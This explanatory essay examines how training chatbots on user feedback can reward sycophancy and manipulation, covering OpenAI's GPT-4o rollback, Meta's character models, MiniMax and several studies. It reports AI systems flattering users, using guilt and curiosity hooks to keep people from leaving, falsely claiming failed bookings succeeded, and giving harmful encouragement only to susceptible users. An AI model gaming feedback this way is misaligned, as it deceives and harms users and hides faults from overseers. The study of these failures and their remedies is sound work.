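Adding a new reward can weaken the primary reward's influence even if the primary reward's weight stays the same, because only the proportions between the weights matter. Suppose the primary reward has a weight of 1 and developers add a thumbs reward with the same spread and a weight of 0.5. The primary reward then supplies two thirds of the total weight instead of all of it. OpenAI never published the real weights. It also published no comparison that removes one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs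 reward.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with current and former employees, reports that several candidate versions had reached the A/B test. Users preferred the replies of one, called HH inside the company, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

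Reply feedback and return visits therefore both favored HH. If every signal in a weighted sum favors the same version, that version scores highest under any positive weights. Ranking HH lower would have required a different kind of evidence, such as a test for sycophancy, which OpenAI's release checks did not include.

OpenAI did have people test the model, HH, by talking to it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt "slightly" off, and others were concerned about its tone. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users. OpenAI released it anyway because the results from users were positive, a decision it later called wrong. After two days of complaints, it changed the model's standing instructions, and on April 28 it began to withdraw the update.

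Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that investigated found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But the late March version that OpenAI restored had a milder form of the same problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. If the earlier version was already too agreeable, the new reward based on thumbs ratings can't be the whole explanation.

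Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article, that a shift towards user feedback helped make GPT-4o sycophantic and significantly raised engagement. According to the longer text of the article, reproduced by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, ChatGPT showed people two replies side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Staff called this "local user preference optimization".

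Early versions of GPT-4o given a lot of this training barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models. The LM Arena results are weak evidence that the models had become more useful, because the site measures almost the same thing that the training rewarded. Some employees had warned that relying too much on such signals could make the model unsafe.

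### What OpenAI has measured since

OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it cares less about clicks and time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign of usefulness. It said it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness.

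These are measures of the product, and the statement does not say which of them, if any, are used in the training reward. Tracking return visits would not have prevented the April release, since HH did well on that measure. A measure of whether users accomplished what they came for would be closer to the real aim, but the statement gives no method for obtaining one.

A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives companies another reason not to treat heavy use as proof that their users are doing well. The researchers recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not show that heavy use caused those outcomes, because lonely people may use a chatbot more.

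OpenAI still aimed for growth. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less agreeable, and some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December Altman asked employees for "better use of user signals", as Schechner and colleagues report. OpenAI says it has adjusted its training so that these signals don't have too much influence, and that it balances them with expert review and safety tests. It has not given figures for the new balance.

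GPT-4o kept a small, devoted following. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers after the complaints about GPT-5, then announced that it would retire the model on February 13, 2026. By then, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at 100,000 people. Some described a bond with the model that its successors could not replace. A reward that counts every session equally could give such attached users a lot of influence.

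### CharacterFlywheel: user signals kept out of reinforcement learning

Meta was more cautious with its AI characters, which people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind them, which started from Llama 3.1. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and Meta tested the other eight on users afterwards, each for a week.

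The stated goal was engagement, which the researchers measured in two ways:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar Y_i, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

Ȳ is the share of periods in the test when user i was active, S is the user's total engagement, and A is 1 if the user engaged at all and 0 otherwise. Breadth therefore covers everyone in the test, while depth averages only over people who used the characters. Depth can rise because casual users leave. If one person sends 30 messages and another sends 10, the average is 20, and it rises to 30 when the second person stops. Breadth falls in that case, so both numbers are needed to interpret the change.

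The paper describes a reward with two parts. The main score comes from a preference model trained on annotators' choices between replies. Other models predict whether users will continue the conversation within ten minutes, send a heart, give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write explicit feedback. In practice, Nie and colleagues guided reinforcement learning with the preference model. They used only two of the user signals, continuing and thumbs-up, and only to help select training examples.

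That selection works in three steps:

1. A model writes several replies to a message from real conversations.
2. The reward models rank the replies.
3. If the best reply scores above a threshold, it becomes an example for the next version to imitate.

User signals still influence the model through these examples, but training can't keep finding new replies that raise those signals. As with Chai's method, it can only select from replies that existing models already write.

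The researchers give four reasons for this restriction. The first two concern when people click. Users often skip rating a clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups learns to favor wordy answers over questions. Users also tend to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the model learns to favor flattery. Both happen in the spreadsheet session.

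The other two reasons concern the surrounding conversation. The ratio of positive to negative feedback varies between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can predict a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the type of use, regardless of the reply's quality. The model also relies too heavily on how satisfied the user seemed in earlier turns.

GRPO removes part of this error because it compares replies that share the same history. But a policy could still raise its score by steering the conversation towards uses that get more thumbs-up.

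### The failure of version 12

Before releasing a version, Meta checked its win rate, the share of comparisons in which a reward model scored the new version's reply above the old one's. Successful versions usually won between 50% and 65%. Version 12 won 70.7% on conversations from users, which looked like an unusually large improvement, but only 43.7% on conversations from internal testers. In the A/B test, breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. The previous version had raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%.

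Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy had shifted toward replies that the reward model could no longer score reliably. Emoji use had also risen sharply in versions 11 and 12. They decided to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally near 60%. (Elsewhere the paper puts the limit at 70%.) Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again, with version 14 gaining 8.8% in breadth and 11.2% in depth.

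The limit is based on a single failure, and the team also changed its annotation guidelines and training data after version 12, so the recovery may be partly due to those changes. It is also unclear whether user signals caused the failure, because the main reward came from annotators, and a policy can overfit to their judgments too.

One reason is that a reward model goes out of date as conversations change. Meta trained a preference model on data up to November 2024, then tested it on the next batch of comparisons, from December, which annotators made while chatting with the characters. It identified the preferred reply in only 54.6% of cases, little better than guessing. A successor also trained on December data reached 66.9%. Newer conversations also helped in training the chatbot itself. In another A/B test, using prompts from the latest model's conversations instead of older ones raised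 depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%.

Reinforcement learning in this project trained only the final reply in a conversation, keeping the earlier turns fixed and not counting later ones. The researchers did not divide a week's engagement among the replies that produced it. Instead, they used session-level feedback from A/B tests to judge which version of the chatbot or training method was better.

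Engagement also depends on features that have little to do with the quality of the text. Letting users ask for images raised breadth by 1.7%, and a later version in which the characters offered images unprompted gained another 2.1%, alongside other improvements. Neither measure of engagement shows whether people benefited from the time they spent.

The model's other abilities also changed. By version 7 it scored 50.5% on a set of difficult mathematics problems, while the Llama model used for comparison scored 68.0%, and its score on one programming test fell from 86.0% to 66.6%. But it became better at staying in character. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, partly because annotators marked and rewrote such replies.

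### MiniMax: annotators in place of users

MiniMax, a Chinese company, runs the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye. Its paper *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* describes how it trained M2-her, a model it released for these apps in January 2026. The company had found that when it trained models directly on raw feedback, whether likes, number of turns or session length, they either drifted towards controversial and clickbait-like replies or fell back on average ones and lost their variety.

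For M2-her, MiniMax collected feedback from a large team of annotators who used the apps as ordinary users would. It grouped them by how active they were, how they interacted and when they worked, so that one group's habits would not distort the data. It then estimated which signals predicted satisfaction. A final filter, applied to the training data instead of the reward, removed replies that people had enjoyed but that failed a basic quality check, such as broken but funny text. The company also stopped training when the variety of the model's replies dropped, which often happened by the second pass through the data.

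Session length was a good predictor of satisfaction, and the number of turns was a weaker one. OpenAI, by contrast, writes that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. Both can be right for their own products, so a weight on session length that suits one app could harm another.

MiniMax found that people in role-play chats press the retry button mostly at turning points in a story, such as a confession of love, to get the version of the scene they like best. Chai's label treated every retry as a sign of a poor reply. Chai still saw a large gain in retention, which suggests that a signal can be useful even when many retries mean something else.

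MiniMax also had a problem with A/B tests. Long-time users often rejected a new model, even one the company considered better, because a familiar character suddenly sounded different. Some complained publicly or switched back. To separate a model's quality from users' reaction to the change, MiniMax had to test new models on characters that users had not met before. Return visits after an update can reflect both effects in any chatbot that people have grown attached to.

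The company reports no A/B results for M2-her and no comparison showing what each correction contributed. Its main evidence is that M2-her ranked first on the company's own benchmark, in which models hold 100-turn conversations with simulated users. The benchmark measures faults such as confusing two characters or speaking for the user, so it can show that M2-her makes fewer of these mistakes, but not that the feedback training made users more satisfied.

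## How can a model raise the score without serving the user, and what limits this?

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely, whatever the reason for their scores, so a chatbot can raise a combined score without becoming more useful. It can concentrate on the part of the score that is easiest to raise, write replies that a reward model overrates, or influence the person who gives the feedback.

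### Raising the easiest part of the sum

Suppose a reply earns one point for a warm tone and another for solving the user's problem. Before training, half of the replies are warm, but only 2% solve a particular hard problem. More than 99% of groups of eight replies include both warm replies and ones that aren't warm, but only about 15% include a reply that solves the problem. Nearly every update therefore favors warmth, while most contain no information about how to solve the problem.

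*COPO* (2025), a paper on training methods for mathematical reasoning, describes how a model rewarded separately for format and correctness can quickly learn the format and neglect the reasoning. Soon all the replies in a group have the right format and the wrong answer, so every advantage is zero and learning stops. A chatbot could get stuck in the same way if all its replies were friendly but wrong.

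### Exploiting a reward model's errors

A reward model's score for a reply is the reply's true value plus an error, so the highest-scoring reply tends to be overrated. Suppose true values and errors are independent, follow a bell curve and each have a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of four replies then scores about 1.46 above average, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 scores about 4.6 above average. In both cases, half of the margin is real quality and half is error.

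In this simple case, users still get better replies. They get worse ones if the reward model overrates bad replies the most, which becomes more likely as training moves the policy toward replies unlike those the reward model learned from. Version 12 of Meta's character model fits this pattern, since its predicted win rate was high but its engagement was disappointing. The goodbyes from the model Meta trained on love reactions are a milder case.

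Some errors are systematic. *Who's in Charge?* tested a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. On artificial prompts, the model sometimes preferred the reply that was more likely to distort the user's beliefs or take over a personal decision.

### Influencing the user

Feedback on a reply depends partly on the user's beliefs and mood, which a chatbot can change. It may earn a thumbs-up by falsely reporting that it has booked a flight. Over several turns, it may talk the user out of a request it can't fulfill, so the user never sees it fail. It can also lengthen a session by holding back an answer or making the user feel guilty about leaving.

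*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, chatting briefly and then saying it was leaving, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this. The audit cannot show whether reinforcement learning caused the behavior, because companies can also write instructions that produce it.

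The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults. Each person chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot replied with one of six scripted lines, and the person could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the farewell | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
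|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in role-play) | 63 | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Complains that the user is leaving early | 43 | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70.0 |

All five tactics kept people longer, but enjoyment did not explain the effect. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment unchanged. The hint worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation. In a sample of people who wrote again after a manipulative reply, 75% said again that they wanted to leave, and many stayed only to be polite. A reward for session length would still count every extra message as a success.

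### Williams et al.: training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training alone would produce such tactics. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model from Meta. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who rated its replies. The researchers then made the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely, using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a training method that uses replies individually marked good or bad.

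The tests covered four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy-like chats, users wanted approval for something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for giving it.
- In booking chats, the booking tool always failed, but users could not see the error.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. If they did, they had a good experience and rated later replies more highly.
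- In political chats, users rewarded agreement with their opinions.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks when giving advice, and agreed with extreme political views. The researchers designed all the simulated users in these first runs to reward bad behavior, and they acknowledge that the advice setup is unrealistic.

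They therefore changed the therapy chats so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. These users' background descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others appeared independent. The model learned to give the susceptible users harmful encouragement and the rest sound advice. It could still do this when the descriptions did not call the users gullible, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

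Harmful encouragement is hard to notice when a chatbot gives it only to the few users it pleases. Suppose sound advice pleases 98% of users and harmful encouragement pleases the other 2%. A chatbot that always gives sound advice satisfies 98% of users, while one that gives each group what pleases it satisfies everyone. In an A/B test, changing from the first to the second would look like a gain of two percentage points.

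Adding safety examples improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but had little effect on the harmful behavior, even when they made up 75% of the training data. After training on user feedback, the model often scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the difference from the original model disappeared.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. None of the four versions of this filter worked best in every setting. In the booking chats, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model began to discourage people from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. In the therapy and political chats, the filter caught most of the obvious cases, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline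 ones it missed.

Reading the model's reasoning would not reliably have exposed the problem either. When the researchers asked the trained model to reason before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

These were small models and simulated users, and the training looked at most a few turns ahead because longer training was unstable. Evidence from real users is similar but less dramatic. *Who's in Charge?* found that severe distortion of a user's beliefs was a risk in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations with Claude. Among conversations that users left feedback on, the share with a moderate or severe risk appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, and a change in who leaves feedback could explain it.

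### Can the levels check one another?

Combining signals reduces errors that differ from one signal to the next, but not an error that they share. Suppose signal k measures a reply's quality q, plus a bonus for flattery f and some random noise:

$$s_k = q + c_k f + \varepsilon_k$$

With weights that add up to 1, the combined score is

$$\sum_k w_k s_k = q + \Big(\sum_k w_k c_k\Big) f + \sum_k w_k\,\varepsilon_k$$

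Averaging the signals reduces their independent noise. But if flattery adds 0.5 to each signal, it also adds 0.5 to the average. Only a signal that flattery lowers can cancel this increase.

Researchers can test whether flattery affects signals at different levels in the same way by asking people both to rate the replies and to say whether they would return to the chatbot. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported two such experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The version published in *Science* in 2026 added a third, for a total of 2,405 participants.

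In two of the experiments, people imagined being in a dispute in which readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. One experiment also varied how human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether it supposedly came from a person or an AI. In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed it to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

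The table shows how the replies that took the person's side changed the answers, in points on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, style varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
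| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Flattery raised both the rating and people's intention to return. In the live chat, their intention to return was 13% higher and their willingness to repair the relationship was 10% lower. The effect on their judgment remained even when the style was colder or they were told that the text came from an AI.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version, so some of the difference may come from people disliking a chatbot that condemns them rather than enjoying one that flatters them. The researchers also recorded what participants said they intended to do, not whether they came back. Still, Cheng and colleagues show that a rating and a measure of return can share a bias, as both did for the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

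*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in models trained on people's own feedback. The researchers invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier. They had used ratings from the original 1,500 participants to train two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One learned from everyone's ratings together, and the other also learned a small set of numbers for each person. The returning participants compared these two versions with the original model and with a model given a written description of the participant, without being told which was which.

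| Model | Favorite after the first reply | Rating of whole conversation, compared with original (0–100) | Weekly price people would pay, compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.0% | | |
| Written description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Trained on ratings, personalized | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |

The two trained models did better on the first reply, the whole conversation and the hypothetical payments. They were also more sycophantic, by 0.50 points on a 10-point scale, and behaved more like a friend, by 0.63 points. People gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

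People's behavior often disagreed with their stated preferences, but it did not correct the bias. The model that people answered first, or wrote most to, matched their stated favorite only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The personalized model also received more attention and longer messages than the original. A signal can disagree with the others because it is noisy, not because it favors more honest replies.

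Feedback at one level can correct feedback at another when a tactic pleases or holds users at first but annoys them later. In the farewell studies, pleading nearly tripled the time people stayed but raised their intention to quit from 46 to 70, so a reward for return visits could offset the reward for session length. Hinting that the chatbot had one more thing to say kept people even longer without raising their intention to quit, so a reward for return visits would probably not discourage that tactic.

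### Why not rely on annotators instead?

Developers might train only on paid annotators' judgments to avoid the risk that users' feedback rewards manipulation, but Han and colleagues point out that annotators' preferences are a proxy too. Annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and their priorities may differ from those of the people who use the chatbot.

Users also have information that annotators lack. The person with the spreadsheet can run the formula and check the total, while an annotator reading the transcript may only see that the formula looks plausible.

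*PRISM-X* provides some evidence that feedback from the people in a conversation adds something useful. Meta had already trained the original Llama on its own preference data, but participants preferred the versions trained further on their feedback. Longer replies explain part of this preference, especially for the version trained on everyone's ratings. The trained models' replies were also more specific, the trait most strongly linked to high ratings. Multiplying each trait's increase by the strength of its link with ratings gives about 2.2 rating points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for friend-like behavior. These estimates are rough and correlational, but they suggest that people were rewarding more than flattery.

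One advantage of using annotators is that the model usually has no information about who will judge its reply, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses as it did with the 2% of users who were susceptible. But it can still learn what persuades annotators in general. Williams and colleagues cite experiments by Wen's team in which training on annotators' feedback led models to mislead the people who checked their answers.

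The choice also affects which user signals developers should collect. Kirk and colleagues asked participants how acceptable they found different ways of personalizing a chatbot. Methods based on ratings or stated preferences averaged 74 out of 100, while methods that inferred preferences from chat history, demographics or psychological traits averaged 53.

### Remedies and the faults they address

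Gates and separate normalisation help when the easiest part of a sum takes over. Other faults need different remedies:

| Fault | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The policy moves beyond the replies that the reward model can judge | Limits on drift, early stopping | Genuine improvements also become harder to reach |
| The score rises while quality falls | A separate measure kept out of training | Human ratings or extra tests for every version |
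| One reward model overrates an unusual reply | Several reward models, counting the lowest score | More computing, and less credit for good but unfamiliar replies |
| Users rate a reply before they know its consequences | Ratings given after the consequences | A long wait, or reliance on a simulation |

**Limits on drift and early stopping.** The penalty for drifting from the reference model has an exact effect in theory. The best policy under the penalty is

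$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If one reply's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, training multiplies its odds relative to the other reply by 7.4 when β is 0.1 and by 1.6 when β is 0.4. The multiplier is the same whether the extra 0.2 comes from a correct formula or a compliment.

The penalty therefore works best against replies that the starting model almost never writes, such as gibberish. A one-in-a-million reply is still rare after a sevenfold increase. The penalty is much weaker against flattery, because ordinary chatbots already flatter people. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Meta's training for love reactions also included a drift penalty, but the unnecessary goodbyes still appeared.

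Early stopping has a similar limitation. It helps if quality first improves and then declines, as it did in Moskovitz and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments. In Williams's experiments, harmful behavior emerged within a few rounds, and the version with the highest reward was harmful. Developers need a measure other than the reward to know when to stop.

**Measures kept out of training.** In the translation experiments by Ichihara and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini judged the results but played no part in training. For the Llama model, its verdict contradicted the training scores:

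| Llama model | Accuracy score | Readability score | Sum | Judge prefers it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.32 | |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 35.6% |
| Signals normalised separately | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 68.8% |

The GRPO model had the highest total training score, but the judge ranked it last. The result was less clear for another model, Sarashina. GRPO lowered its accuracy score from 0.66 to 0.62, yet the judge preferred the trained version 66% of the time. A fall in one training score therefore does not always mean that the translations have become worse overall.

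A separate measure also has to cover the conversations where the fault occurs. The benchmarks in Williams's experiments did not include the cues that identified susceptible users, so they missed the problem. GPT-4o-mini could recognize obvious harm in conversations like those used for training, but often missed the subtle steering in the booking and advice chats. Rare faults require large samples. If a problem affects one in 1,000 conversations, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no example.

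Separate measures also stop being independent checks if developers repeatedly use them to choose among versions of the model. Developers may then choose a version because it exploits a judge's errors, even though that judge never supplied a reward during training.

**Several reward models.** Developers can train several reward models on different samples of feedback and count only the lowest score. In this hypothetical example, three models score three replies:

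| Reply | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Strange, overrated by one model | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Wrong but flattering | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The strange reply has a slightly higher average score than the correct one, but ranking by the lowest score puts the correct reply ahead. The flattering reply ranks first by both measures because all three models learned from users who like flattery, so the models' agreement doesn't show that the reply serves the user.

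Using different kinds of judges can help more. In Williams's experiments, a conversation could count as a good example only if it pleased the user and also passed GPT-4o-mini's check. This simple filter often reduced harm, but the switch from lying about bookings to discouraging them shows that training can produce faults that both judges miss.

A shopper may be happy with a chatbot's advice until the television arrives without the promised feature. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore collects ratings after showing the rater what happened next. The method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, uses a language model to simulate the user's decision and its outcome, so developers do not have to wait for real consequences.

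The difference lies in what the rating depends on. Let s be the true facts about a product and U(s) its value to the user:

$$\text{immediate rating} \approx \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(s \mid \text{chatbot's claims})}[U(s)], \qquad \text{hindsight rating} \approx \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(s)}[U(s)]$$

Here b is what the user believes after the conversation, and P is the simulator's distribution of possible outcomes. The chatbot can raise the first number by making false claims, but this won't raise the second if the simulator works out the outcome without using those claims. Even if the simulator is sometimes wrong, the chatbot still can't raise the second number by exaggerating.

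In the main test, a simulated shopper needed a product with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution. The chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, while the shopper had to ask. The researchers measured the actual benefit as

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the shopper buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product lacks the required feature} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable product}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

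A shopper who pays $500 when a suitable product costs $400 therefore gets a benefit of 0.8. Training on immediate ratings steadily raised simulated shoppers' satisfaction, while their benefit declined and eventually became negative. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Because the decline was steady, stopping early would have limited the damage but not prevented it. Training on hindsight ratings raised both satisfaction and benefit.

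Liang and colleagues then tested two trained Llama-3-8B models on 200 people, using prewritten answers from each model. Participants rated the service after their decision and again after learning whether the product met their needs. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Training | Rating before outcome (1–5) | Rating after outcome (1–5) | Actual benefit | Regret |
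|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so they did not show that one model was misleading people. The same people could tell the difference once they knew the outcome. This supports using feedback from users, provided that developers collect it late enough.

Training on hindsight ratings in the shopping task also improved the model's average score on tests of false statements, from 0.44 to 0.50. But its sycophancy score on the benchmark fell only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667.

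Shopping suits this method because someone can check whether a television has 8K resolution. The researchers note that a simple simulation may miss consequences that unfold in stages over a long time. Simulated raters can also differ from real people. When GPT-4o played the participants in *PRISM-X*, it ranked the four models in the same order as people did overall. But it identified an individual's favorite only 32% of the time, and it valued friend-like behavior less than people did. A simulation could therefore underestimate how strongly a chatbot's companionship attracts users.

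Even real hindsight helps only if the user discovers the harm. *Who's in Charge?* describes people who sent messages written by Claude and later regretted it, saying the words were not their own. Their later ratings would probably have been lower. Others acted on conspiracy theories that the chatbot had confirmed and may have remained satisfied. If a chatbot talks someone out of apologizing to a friend, that person may also rate the advice just as highly a month later, because nobody asks how the friend was affected.
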